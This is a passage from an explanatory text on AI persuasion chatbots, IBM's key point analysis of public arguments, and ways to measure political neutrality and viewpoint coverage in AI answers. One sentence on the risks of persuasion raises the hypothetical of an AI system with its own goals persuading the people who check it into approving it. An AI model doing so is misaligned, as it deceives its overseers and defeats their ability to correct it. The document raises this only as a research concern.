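Johns Hopkins says that VIRA is meant to support informed decisions, and calls vaccination a personal choice. But Gretz and colleagues present it as a response to vaccine hesitancy, and one of its answers is that pregnant women "should go get their vaccine!" The people who wrote the answers had settled on a position before anyone used VIRA, so it is a persuader by the definition at the start of this section, though a restrained one, even with good medical evidence for that position.

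There is no good evidence on whether the chatbot changed anybody's mind. Weeks, Sangha and colleagues (2023), in *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot for Young Adults*, asked 58 people to try it. 88% found it easy to navigate, and half agreed that it understood them well. But 55 of the 58 had already had a vaccine, and the researchers had excluded anyone who was certain to refuse one. They measured usability, not opinion change, and called for randomised trials.

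Gretz and colleagues cite a study of a vaccination chatbot other than VIRA, in which 20% of participants became more favourable to the vaccine. The participants were recruited crowd workers, whereas VIRA was public and had to attract its own users. It held 8,088 conversations in ten months. After filtering, about 6,300 messages remained from July 2021 and about 400 from April 2022.

### Whether to build persuaders

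Persuasive systems are easiest to justify when nearly everyone shares the goal and the audience lacks information. A chatbot can answer a worried person at any hour, in private. One young person in the study by Weeks and colleagues felt less need to "watch my words" with VIRA than with a doctor. Johns Hopkins hopes to see similar chatbots for subjects such as quitting smoking, donating blood and voting.

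Somebody still has to decide which goals qualify, and a health department that has built software to persuade people to get vaccinated could also use it to promote a more disputed policy. Supporters can reply that governments have always run campaigns, and that people can allow for a persuader's purpose if it is disclosed. Disclosure may not help much, however. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. A different label, saying who paid for the message and what they want, might work better.

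AI persuaders could also leave people better informed, since the most effective ones supply so much information. That depends on their accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Existing political advocacy is also often selective or misleading, so a fairly accurate AI could still improve on it. Prepared answers like VIRA's are a safer way to prevent false claims, but they are less flexible, which may be why only half of VIRA's test users felt that it understood them.

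Cheap AI persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p. But governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns could buy the same technology and use far more of it. Equal access wouldn't fully solve this, because the companies that supply the models would still decide which positions the models argue for.

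People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that the effects fade and that few people will discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length of a policy chat. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will permanently change what a whole population believes, but it is weaker where a single decision matters. An opinion that lasts a week is enough to change a vote, and a donor who regrets a gift a month later has still given the money. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the case of an AI system with its own goals persuading the people whose job is to check it. It would only have to convince a few people, perhaps only until they approved it.

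## Summarising what many people say: key point analysis

In 2019, while Project Debater was still appearing in public, IBM's team began using its technology to report what large numbers of people think. The software took short arguments from the public instead of from newspapers and covered both sides.

### Speech by Crowd

Speech by Crowd let anyone type an argument for or against a motion on a website, whereas newspapers mostly print the opinions of journalists and the people they interview. The software then turned each side's contributions into a speech. IBM first showed it in January 2019 at CES, a technology fair, where one of the motions was to ban gambling. In May, according to ITU's *IBM Project Debater visits the United Nations*, IBM asked the public for arguments again, on whether social media brings more harm than good.

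The early speeches were clumsy. In one against vegetarianism, quoted by TNW (2019), the system said it would discuss health and the "massively negative impact on meat production", which many vegetarians would regard as a benefit, and then "also mention culture".

Kahn (2019), in *IBM's A.I. Can Now Mine People's Collective Thoughts*, reported that Slonim thought free text was better than a survey because people could give any opinion they liked. A survey on preschool might offer only "for", "against" and "don't know". People writing freely could also propose giving the money to parents, or support a subsidy for poor families only. But free text helps only if the software keeps such views in its summary.

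### The Cambridge Union debate

On 21 November 2019, IBM demonstrated Speech by Crowd at the Cambridge Union in a debate on the motion that AI will bring more harm than good. IBM had collected more than 1,100 arguments online in the week before. In about two minutes, the software classified 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded the rest as irrelevant. Project Debater then gave the opening speech for each side, and two people on each side continued the debate.

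Mitchell, in *Debating with Robots*, lists the five points in each speech, which are shortened here.

| More harm than good | More good than harm |
|---|---|
| AI isn't human, so its moral decisions will be limited | AI will do repetitive work and reduce human error |
| Biased data will lead to discrimination | People will have more leisure |
| Workers will lose their jobs | Some industries will gain jobs |
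| People will become lazy, and life will lose its human element | Medicine and transport will improve, and AI will inspire new music |
| Rogue actors will be able to do more harm | Life will get better in general, because machines follow human laws |

The summary covered many topics in little depth. Its paragraph on employment made the same point three times, saying that AI would make people lose their jobs, displace workers and put people out of employment. Mitchell suggests that this was partly because the website allowed only a few hundred characters per argument and no links or footnotes. The speeches Project Debater built from newspaper articles had often cited studies, but the website's contributors had no easy way to provide them.

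Kahn reported that Slonim acknowledged the system had used an argument about bias on the wrong side. A mistake like this mainly hurts the speaker in an ordinary debate, but in a summary of public opinion it also attributes to contributors a view they don't hold.

The human speakers used the summary. Mitchell counted 17 references to Project Debater in their speeches, six of them to specific arguments it had made. In the audience vote, 52.1% opposed the motion, but this doesn't measure how well the system summarised the contributions.

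### *That's Debatable*

The IBM-sponsored television series *That's Debatable* used a newer version of the technology, called *key point analysis*, which reported each point and how many people had made it. Kahn (2020) reports in *IBM showcases latest A.I. advancements on Bloomberg's "That's Debatable" TV show* that Slonim said this was important for decision-makers.

The motion for the first episode, in October 2020, was "It's time to redistribute the wealth". IBM received 3,508 submissions, considered 1,600 of them usable and reduced those to 20 key points. Of the usable arguments, 56% supported the motion and 44% opposed it.

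The software had therefore removed 1,908 submissions, or 54%, before calculating these shares. IBM says it removed irrelevant and neutral submissions, but doesn't say how many of each. The breakdown matters because this standard excludes carefully undecided answers as well as obscene jokes. In the separate poll of the programme's virtual audience, 23% were undecided before the debate, according to IBM (2020). The 56–44 split excludes such people. For the second episode, the website asked for an argument for or against the motion, as Shore Fire Media announced, so some undecided people may not have written.

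The percentages for individual points also need careful reading, because they seem to have different bases. IBM reported that about 20% of the analysed submissions complained of too much inequality, and that 15% of the opposing arguments warned that redistribution would discourage hard work. Taken literally, the first figure is a share of all 1,600 arguments, or about 320, and the second is a share of the 704 opposing ones, or about 106. The complaint about inequality was therefore about three times as common as the warning about hard work.

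IBM presented the results as an insight into global public opinion. However, the contributors had chosen to take part, and people with strong opinions are more likely to do that. Key point analysis can't correct for this self-selection because it only counts what contributors wrote.

### Scoring the quality of an argument

The software had to tell good arguments from bad ones, both to write speeches and to find short statements that could represent many others. CDRinfo's *IBM to Present Latest Developments of Project Debater at Artificial Intelligence Conference* describes two ways IBM's researchers collected human judgements. In work that Assaf Toledo and colleagues published in 2019, people either chose the better of two arguments or judged a single argument on its own.

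People use rating scales very differently, so when people judged a single argument, the researchers asked them only whether its quality was high or low. The argument's score was the share who answered "high", so 9 out of 12 gave a score of 0.75.

In 2020, Shai Gretz and colleagues used the single-argument method on about 30,000 arguments covering 71 topics, five times as many arguments as any earlier public collection of its kind. Slonim told Kahn that between 10 and 15 people judged each argument. The team then trained a version of BERT to predict the scores of new arguments.

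Kahn described these ratings as judgements of how persuasive the arguments were. A tool for reporting public opinion therefore used a standard suited to a debater. One highly rated argument from CES was that gambling offers false hope and hurts the poorest people most. A gambler's rambling account of losing a house might be more useful to a government, but it would probably score lower.

### What a key point is

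A *key point* is a short statement that sums up many similar arguments, reported with the number of arguments that match it. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, say a key point should be general enough to match a significant share of the arguments but specific enough to be informative. For example, "Homeschooling is bad for children" would match almost every argument for banning homeschooling but explain very little.

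Their summary of 222 arguments about a ban shows how the result looks. The wording is shortened here.

| For a ban (106 arguments) | Matches | Against a ban (116 arguments) | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools develop social skills | 61 | Parents should be free to choose | 28 |
| Parents aren't qualified teachers | 20 | It often suits children with particular needs | 25 |
| Nobody can regulate homeschooling | 15 | Teaching can follow the child's pace | 21 |
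| Schools provide better education | 9 | Schools have violence and bullying | 21 |
| | | Home is a good place to learn | 13 |
| | | Parents can give more attention | 7 |

A reader can see that one concern dominates the case for a ban, while the case against it is more varied. Project Debater's speeches didn't show this.

In this first version, a professional debater wrote up to seven key points per side without seeing the arguments. People then matched arguments on 28 topics to these points, and 72.5% of the arguments matched at least one. Public arguments are thus fairly predictable, much as Orbach and colleagues had found with debaters' speeches.

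### From ten arguments to two key points

Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, replaced the expert with software that finds key points among the contributions. For debate motions, it works on each side separately:

1. Choose candidates. These are single sentences of up to 12 words with a predicted quality above 0.7. Sentences that start with a pronoun are excluded, because "they" or "it" may make no sense alone.
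2. Score how well each argument matches each candidate, from 0 to 1. The team trained a neural network to do this on pairs of arguments and key points that people had labelled.
3. Assign each argument to its best candidate if the score is above a threshold, which the team set at 0.856.
4. Rank the candidates by their number of matches. Remove any that is too similar to a higher-ranked one, and reassign its arguments.
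5. Keep the highest-ranked candidates and report their counts.

Suppose ten people support the motion "We should subsidize preschool". Arguments 1, 4 and 5 are short and clear enough to be candidate key points. The table shows made-up scores for each match.

| Argument | Candidate 1 | Candidate 4 | Candidate 5 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preschool helps poor children catch up | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1 |
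| 2. Poor children start school behind, and preschool narrows the gap | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3. The children who gain most are those whose parents can't pay | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4. Preschool gives disadvantaged children a better start | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 5. Subsidies let parents return to work | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 6. I got my job back because the town paid for my son's place | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 5 |
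| 7. Mothers could go back to work sooner if preschool cost less | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 5 |
| 8. Pay for poor children, but let other families pay for themselves | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 9. Preschool staff are badly paid and this could raise their wages | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.31 | None |
| 10. my daughter is deaf and preschool is where she gets to sign with other kids | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.06 | None |

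Candidate 1 has four matches, candidate 5 has three and candidate 4 has only itself. Candidates 1 and 4 mean nearly the same thing. Their scores against each other are 0.93 and 0.94, and the average of 0.935 is above the threshold, so the software removes candidate 4 and assigns its argument to candidate 1. The final summary has two key points:

- Preschool helps poor children catch up (5)
- Subsidies let parents return to work (3)

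This summary represents seven of the ten arguments well. The eighth person wants a much smaller subsidy than the motion suggests, but the summary counts them as an ordinary supporter. It leaves out the ninth and tenth people entirely. If the report bases its percentages only on the arguments that matched, it will show 62.5% and 37.5%, and readers won't be able to tell that two people are missing.

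The software can also assign every argument to its nearest key point, with no threshold. The researchers did this in an example about laws that impose long sentences after a third offence. In the example used here, the worry about staff wages would be counted as an argument about parents' jobs, and the deaf child's need to sign with other children as one about poverty. The total would include everyone, but two people would be counted under opinions they hadn't expressed.

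### How accurate the counts are

The team measured this trade-off by having people check a sample of the assignments. The table shows precision at two levels of coverage, the share of arguments that the software assigns to a key point.

| Material | Key points | 60% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments on 43 debate topics | 10 per side | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Survey of residents of Austin, Texas | 20 | 76.3% | 51.4% |
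| Reviews of hotels, cars and electronics | 2 per subject | 73.1% | 56.8% |

The software did best on debate arguments, which it had trained on. In the Austin survey, residents could tell the mayor anything they liked, and when the software had to assign every comment to a key point, almost half the assignments were wrong.

On a smaller set of debate arguments, Bar-Haim and colleagues compared the software's key points with an expert's. At full coverage, precision was 69.6% for the software and 70.8% for the expert. At 40% coverage, the expert's precision was clearly higher, at 94.8% against 84.3%. The similar scores at full coverage came from different lists. Of the software's 70 key points, only 10 were essentially the same as one of the expert's, 32 were related, and 28 were remote or unrelated.

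A key point can also add something that most people didn't write. The largest one in Austin, at 9% of comments, was "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion". Its two best-matching comments complained about traffic and didn't mention a monorail. A city council that read only the summary could conclude that 9% of the comments asked for a monorail. The researchers suggested having a person shorten the key point to "Reduce traffic congestion" and then matching the comments again.

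They also argued that imperfect counts can still be useful. If 10% of comments match a point and half of those matches are wrong, the remaining 5% still make it important. That is reasonable for finding major concerns, but less so for ranking them. In Austin, 74% of the traffic matches were correct, compared with 90% for "Austin needs better public transportation", which had 8% of the comments. Without the wrong matches, traffic falls to about 6.7% and public transport to 7.2%, which reverses their order. Neither figure includes matching comments that the software missed.

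### The 2021 shared task

IBM then invited other researchers to try the same problem. Friedman, Dankin and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task*, report results from 17 teams on three new motions. In one part, the teams' systems matched arguments to an expert's key points. In the other, they also had to produce the key points.

A German team won the matching part. It trained a network to represent matching arguments and key points with similar lists of numbers, and non-matching ones with dissimilar lists. On a measure that reaches 1 only if every scored match is correct, the team achieved 0.789, against 0.674 for IBM's 2020 method. But IBM's method did better when systems also had to find the key points, with 0.885 against 0.818.

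Matching arguments to key points well didn't guarantee accurate counts. For the motion that routine child vaccinations should be mandatory, both systems chose the key point "Vaccines help children grow up healthy and avoid dangerous diseases". IBM's system assigned 35% of its matched arguments to it, and the German team's system assigned 77%. The nearest point on the expert's list had 29%. Part of the gap arose because the German team's list had only three key points and IBM's had seven, but a minister could still receive either figure for the same set of arguments.

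The scoring gave teams little reason to represent unusual opinions well. It counted only the half of each system's matches with the highest confidence, so errors in the other half didn't lower the score. When people compared the lists of key points, the organisers also hid any that matched 1% of the arguments or fewer. In a consultation with 100,000 comments, that cutoff could hide a point made in 1,000 of them.

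One team's system used the supporters' key points to summarise both sides. It scored badly on stance and repetition, but ranked first for how central its points were to the topic. A judge can find every point in a summary relevant without noticing that one side of the debate is missing.

### Where views go missing

Key point analysis can lose or distort people's views even when its counts are accurate.

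In *From Arguments to Key Points*, 4.7% of the arguments matched no key point, and labellers couldn't agree on a match for another 22.8%. One unmatched argument against human cloning was that the world is already overpopulated, a clear and relevant reason that the expert hadn't thought of. The 4.7% would probably be higher in a real consultation, because the researchers had already removed arguments with low quality scores or an unclear side.

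When Bar-Haim and colleagues prepared their data for training and testing, they dropped every key point with fewer than three matching arguments, which removed 135 of the 378 (36%). Some of those may have been points that no contributor made, but the cut-off also left matching systems with few examples of rare opinions to learn from.

The quality filters favour fluent writers. A badly written comment can't become a key point, but the software still counts it if somebody else has made the same point well. The people most at risk of being left out are those whose view nobody has expressed well, like the parent of the deaf child in the example. For debate arguments, the software also first discarded the 10% of contributions with the lowest predicted quality. The team didn't apply that filter to the survey or the reviews, because the quality scores were less reliable there.

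Some technical choices had a similar effect. In the Austin survey, the researchers used only the first sentence of each comment. They then removed very short and very long ones, and any with a character outside the basic English set, such as an accented letter. These filters removed 415 of the 2,840 test comments, or 15%. They could easily have excluded someone who wrote in Spanish because of an accent. This does little harm in an experiment, but a city that used the same settings would ignore some of its residents.

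Matching an argument to a key point can also drop a condition that the argument sets. In one error that Bar-Haim and colleagues found, the software gave a high match score to an argument that women should be allowed to fight if they are strong enough and a key point that any woman who wants to fight should be allowed to. Both support women in combat, so the mistake would hardly matter in a speech for that side. In a summary, it would hide the disagreement over whether to require a physical test, which an army has to settle when it writes its entry rules.

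### Arguments that few people share

*An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues, 2024), from Leiden University and two other Dutch universities, tested directly whether systems handle rare arguments less well. It compared IBM's online service, the German team's system and a 2023 version of ChatGPT on IBM's own arguments, comments from a public consultation on COVID-19 policy, and material from debating websites. The table shows how well each system matched arguments to key points, where 1 is perfect.

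| System | IBM's arguments | COVID-19 consultation | Debating websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| IBM's service | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| German team's system (larger version) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

IBM's service did much worse on kinds of data it hadn't been trained on. ChatGPT was poor at matching throughout, although the measure may have put it at a disadvantage. It answered only "match" or "no match", while the other systems gave graded scores that could be used to rank their matches by confidence.

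The researchers then ranked the key points by how many arguments each had, and tested the systems on the rarest first. Performance fell for rare points, mainly on arguments from IBM and the debating websites, though ChatGPT's fell on all three collections. Rare points were also harder for the systems to generate. Rarity made almost no difference to the German team's system when it matched arguments from the debating websites. It had trained on that collection as well as IBM's, so more varied training data may help protect minority views.

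The rare arguments included points that the common ones didn't make. In the COVID-19 consultation, 64% of the noun phrases in the less common half of the key points didn't appear in the more common half. In IBM's collection the figure was only 17%, probably because IBM had already removed the rarest points. A system tested only on IBM's data could seem much better at covering the range of opinion than it would be in a real consultation. But the consultation data had only 200 arguments, so the 64% figure may not hold elsewhere.

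One result also casts doubt on the usual way of scoring generated key points, by comparing them with a reference list. On the COVID-19 consultation, ChatGPT scored higher when given only the policy proposal than when also given people's comments. Van der Meer and colleagues explain that it copied the commenters' style when given the comments, while the reference list used more neutral language. But a model without the comments has no information about what people said, so it will tend to produce common arguments and miss a problem that only one town has.

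### Reading everything with a large language model

The 2023 ChatGPT couldn't read a large collection at once, so the researchers gave it a random sample of arguments that fitted its input limit. Sampling alone can remove a rare view. If five people out of 1,000 make a point, a random sample of 100 comments has a 59% chance of including none of theirs.

Current models can read thousands of short comments together, so they no longer need to sample in this way, but they may still leave out things they have read. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, small models given conflicting pages made many claims that some of those pages contradicted. The Leiden results can't show how the latest models would perform, since the researchers left out even GPT-4 because of its cost.

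A good test of whether summaries keep rare views would be to add a known view to a real set of comments, for example in five out of 1,000, and check how often it appears in the summary. Researchers could repeat this with the same view written fluently and then badly, to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of style. Overall scores don't show whether rare views are kept, because a system that handles the common points better will score higher even if it omits every rare one.

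Another, simpler remedy is to show people the comments the software couldn't match. Bar-Haim and colleagues proposed using unmatched arguments to find unexpected opinions. According to IBM Research's *Project Debater argues for key point analysis* (2021), people can read up to around 200 comments accurately, and do better than the software up to that point. If 5% of 4,000 comments match nothing, one person could read those 200 in an afternoon.

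This doesn't work as well on the largest collections. IBM analysed more than 550,000 comments from its 2020 employee survey, and at the 4.7% rate from the first study, about 26,000 would match no key point. The company could run the analysis again on those comments alone, where a concern too rare to appear in the main summary might be one of the most common. Someone would still have to read the comments left unmatched after that.

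## What it takes to represent several viewpoints fairly

Key point analysis can count common opinions fairly well and still lose the rare ones, so good counts don't guarantee a fair summary. *Viewpoint preservation* means keeping each view that people hold on a question present, recognisable to its holders and undistorted. It involves five separate requirements:

- Coverage: the text includes the views that people hold.
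- Recognition: the holders of each view agree that the text describes it.
- Equal care: the wording treats each view with the same clarity and respect.
- Prevalence: readers can tell how common each view is.
- Accuracy: the factual statements are true.

Suppose a town council asks 1,000 residents about subsidising preschool. Of these, 600 want subsidies for every family, 300 want them for poor families only, and 100 want none. Each sentence in the table meets one requirement and fails another.

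| Sentence in the summary | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some want subsidies for all, some for poor families only, and some want none | Coverage | Prevalence: one group is six times the size of another |
| 60% want subsidies for all, and 10% want none | Prevalence | Coverage: it omits 300 people |
| The 10% who want no subsidy don't care about poor children | Prevalence | Recognition: they would say parents should pay for their own children |
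| Supporters point out that preschool helps children, while opponents claim it wastes money | Recognition | Equal care: "point out" suggests a fact, and "claim" suggests doubt |
| Supporters say every study has found better grades | Recognition | Accuracy, if some studies found no benefit |

The requirements can also conflict. A resident who wrongly believes that the subsidy would double local taxes will recognise their view in a summary that includes this claim, but the summary will then repeat a false figure. The summary can satisfy both by attributing the belief to the resident and adding the correct figure.

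Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be completely neutral, because its training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. This requires a way to tell which of two answers is fairer, and researchers have proposed several.

### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray is a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, California. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he proposes that when an AI system answers a controversial question, the same percentage of people on each side should call the answer fair to their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this *maximum equal approval* and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

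Under Stray's rule, an AI's answer may persuade people as long as both sides accept it as fair. He rejected the simpler rule that an AI should never change anyone's mind. A model trained to have no effect on people's opinions might hide information or lie whenever the truth would change a user's view.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a formal rule. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The rule selects the answer on the frontier with the smallest difference between the two sides' approval.

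For example, a chatbot might have three possible answers to a question about subsidising preschool:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Argues for the subsidy and briefly mentions an objection | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| B. Gives each side a paragraph | 68% | 66% | 2 points |
| C. Says only that people disagree | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Both sides approve of answer C equally, but both prefer B, so C isn't on the frontier. A and B are both on the frontier because supporters prefer A and opponents prefer B. The rule selects B, which has the smaller gap in approval between the two sides.

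Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American political issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit and collected 1,600 answers from five AI models. For each question, they also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

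| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked the balanced answers almost as much as answers that argued their own side. The rule selected the balanced answer on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's average approval was also nearly equal, but its answers reached the frontier on only one issue, because another answer usually pleased both sides more.

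One objection is that some people don't want the other side included. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. A participant who disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin". But only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low.

Favouring equal approval can also mean a large loss for one side and only a small gain for the other. Suppose one answer gets 75% approval from supporters and 60% from opponents, while another gets 59% and 62%. Both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the second because its difference is only 3 points, even though this raises opponents' approval by 2 points and lowers supporters' by 16. A rule that maximised the approval of the less satisfied side would select the first answer. Stray and colleagues tried this alternative and got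 similar results, so the two rules may rarely conflict in practice.

More seriously, approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Stray and colleagues suggest that people on opposite sides will tend to catch errors, since an error that helps one side will annoy the other. This seems plausible for partisan errors, but neither side would object to a falsehood that both like or that neither notices. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, people were very poor at noticing false claims.

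### Covering the whole range of views

*Overton pluralism* requires an answer to present the whole range of reasonable views. It takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that are acceptable in public discussion. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The score for one answer is:

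coverage = views represented / all reasonable views

To find out which views existed, the researchers asked 1,209 Americans to each write their opinions on three of 60 questions and vote on one another's statements. A program then grouped people who voted similarly. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight AI models represented their perspective. A view counted as represented if its group's average rating was at least 4.

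On gun control, the researchers found six views. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%, would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers also calculate a weighted score, which counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The same answer's weighted score would be 0.66, twice its coverage.

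The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Counting a view as represented if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score only to 0.69, so the models missed many of the same views.

Stray and colleagues object that adding another view can never lower this score, even though a longer answer may be harder to read and please fewer people. A length limit would partly fix this. The sample size is a harder problem to fix. The 1,209 participants each answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one. If 1% of the population holds a view, there is a 55% chance that none of those 60 people hold it, in which case an answer can get full marks without mentioning it.

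Covering many views is also different from avoiding a political slant. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a review of ways to evaluate language models, reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues' scores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A vague answer can avoid favouring either party, but hardly anyone will find their own view in it.

### Measuring diversity without asking people

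Both of these measures need large surveys. In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe an automatic alternative for 2,941 debatable questions. For each question, they collected three to five documents from websites with endings such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 then extracted the points of view and explained each one, and three people checked the results.

Their *perspective diversity* score measures how easily a small language model could reproduce each explanation when given the answer. *Perplexity* is low when the model assigns high probability to the words of a text. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, for example, the perplexity is 10. The score is the sum of the perplexities for all the points of view, so a lower score is better.

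Adding them up can hide an omission, as these made-up scores show:

| Answer | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all three views briefly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Covers two in detail and omits the third | 5 | 5 | 18 | 28 |

The answer with the missing view gets the better score. The measure might also reward an answer that describes a view only to mock it, because the description would still make the view's wording easier to predict. Still, the scores agree quite well with people's judgements. Xu and colleagues compared them with human rankings of 500 answers and found a correlation of 0.825, against 0.706 for asking GPT-4o to grade the answers. The score is therefore useful for comparing models over many questions, but it's weaker evidence that any particular answer is fair.

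Xu and colleagues also check whether an answer acknowledges that people disagree. The 12 models they tested usually did this well, but varied much more in how fully they described the different views.

### Hard cases and false balance

Suppose 95% of a town's residents want to keep the public library and 5% want to sell it. Maximum equal approval gives the two groups equal influence over the answer, whatever their size. The weighted Overton score, by contrast, gives 0.95 to an answer that never mentions the minority. Stray and colleagues allow for versions of their rule in which approval is proportional to group size, but these could also leave the minority dissatisfied. It would be better to treat coverage and prevalence separately. The answer can explain the minority's reasons in a couple of sentences and say that about one resident in 20 agrees with them. The right amount of space also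 depends on what is at stake. If the 5% were residents who would lose their homes under a road scheme, their reasons would deserve more than a proportional share of the space.

*False balance* means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. Giving half of an answer to the library's opponents can mislead readers about public opinion, and giving half to a discredited theory can mislead them about the facts. The same risk arose in American broadcasting, where from 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes the risk that such rules give fringe views equal time, and reports a common belief that many stations avoided controversial subjects.

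None of the three measures reliably prevents false balance about facts. For example, 85% of people who accept that the climate is changing might approve of an accurate answer on the subject, along with 25% of those who don't, while a vague answer gets 60% and 55%. Both answers are on the frontier, so maximum equal approval selects the vague one. Stray and colleagues avoid this by limiting their test to questions of values, such as whether to tax carbon. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' definition includes a false belief if enough people hold it. Xu and colleagues restrict their sources, yet their diagram of the method includes the view that aliens make crop circles.

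Most political questions involve both facts and values, so an answer has to separate them. In the earlier example of 100 studies of preschool, a fair answer would report all the results once, for everybody, and then explain why people who accept them might still disagree about the subsidy. One parent may care more about being able to work than about grades, and a taxpayer may think the subsidy costs too much even if its benefit is real.

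It is also hard to represent a view fairly when its holders state it badly. A resident might write "why should I pay for other people's kids". Stray and colleagues cite the philosopher John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". A summary could improve the comment to "Parents should pay for their own children's care", which the resident would probably accept. Saying that subsidies distort the childcare market might impress an economist more, but it is a different argument. The simplest way to check the new wording is to show it to people who hold the view. Xu and colleagues' score can't detect this kind of mistake, because its points of view come from published documents.

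Maximum equal approval can also fail when a question has more than two positions. Suppose residents hold five views on preschool, and a chatbot has two possible answers. The last two columns show how many people in each group approve of each answer.

| View | Share of residents | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise every family | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Subsidise poor families only | 25% | 40% | 58% |
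| Subsidise only preschools with qualified teachers | 5% | 30% | 56% |
| Give the money to parents instead | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Spend nothing | 15% | 85% | 58% |

If the researchers count the first three groups as "for" and the other two as "against", P gets 62% approval from those in favour and 57.5% from those against, while Q gets 59% and 56.5%. Both sides seem to prefer P, so the rule selects it. But in three of the five groups, which together make up 45% of residents, most people don't approve of P, whereas Q has majority approval in every group. Stray and colleagues say their method can handle more than two sides, but somebody has to identify the other positions first.

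Software may not yet be good at representing several viewpoints fairly. According to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), current language models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a collection of arguments contains. They also misread concessions, as when someone admits that preschool helps poor children but still opposes the subsidy. A summary that lists too many views could make one group look like several, which misrepresents how common each view is even if nobody is left out.

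### Finding a statement people can agree on

A group that has to act together may need more than a fair list of its disagreements. It may need a *consensus statement*, a text that as many members as possible can endorse. Most of the 1,000 residents might endorse a statement that every child deserves a good start and that the council should spend money carefully. But readers can't learn from it who wants a subsidy, so it represents the residents' views badly.

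Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind to write such statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
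2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the rankings as in an election. The voting method prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a new one.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and trained one member of each as a mediator, with bonuses for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

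The machine was better at writing statements the group would endorse, but that doesn't make it better at representing each member. Outside raters saw no clear difference between human and machine statements in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

In other experiments, 64% to 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the original. The groups also became less divided, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. The process changed what people thought, but unlike Project Debater, the system had no position chosen beforehand. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents produced similar results.

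In a later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, the system gave minorities more than proportional weight. They point out that designers can change the voting method to give minorities more or less influence, which makes the choice visible, though somebody still has to make it.

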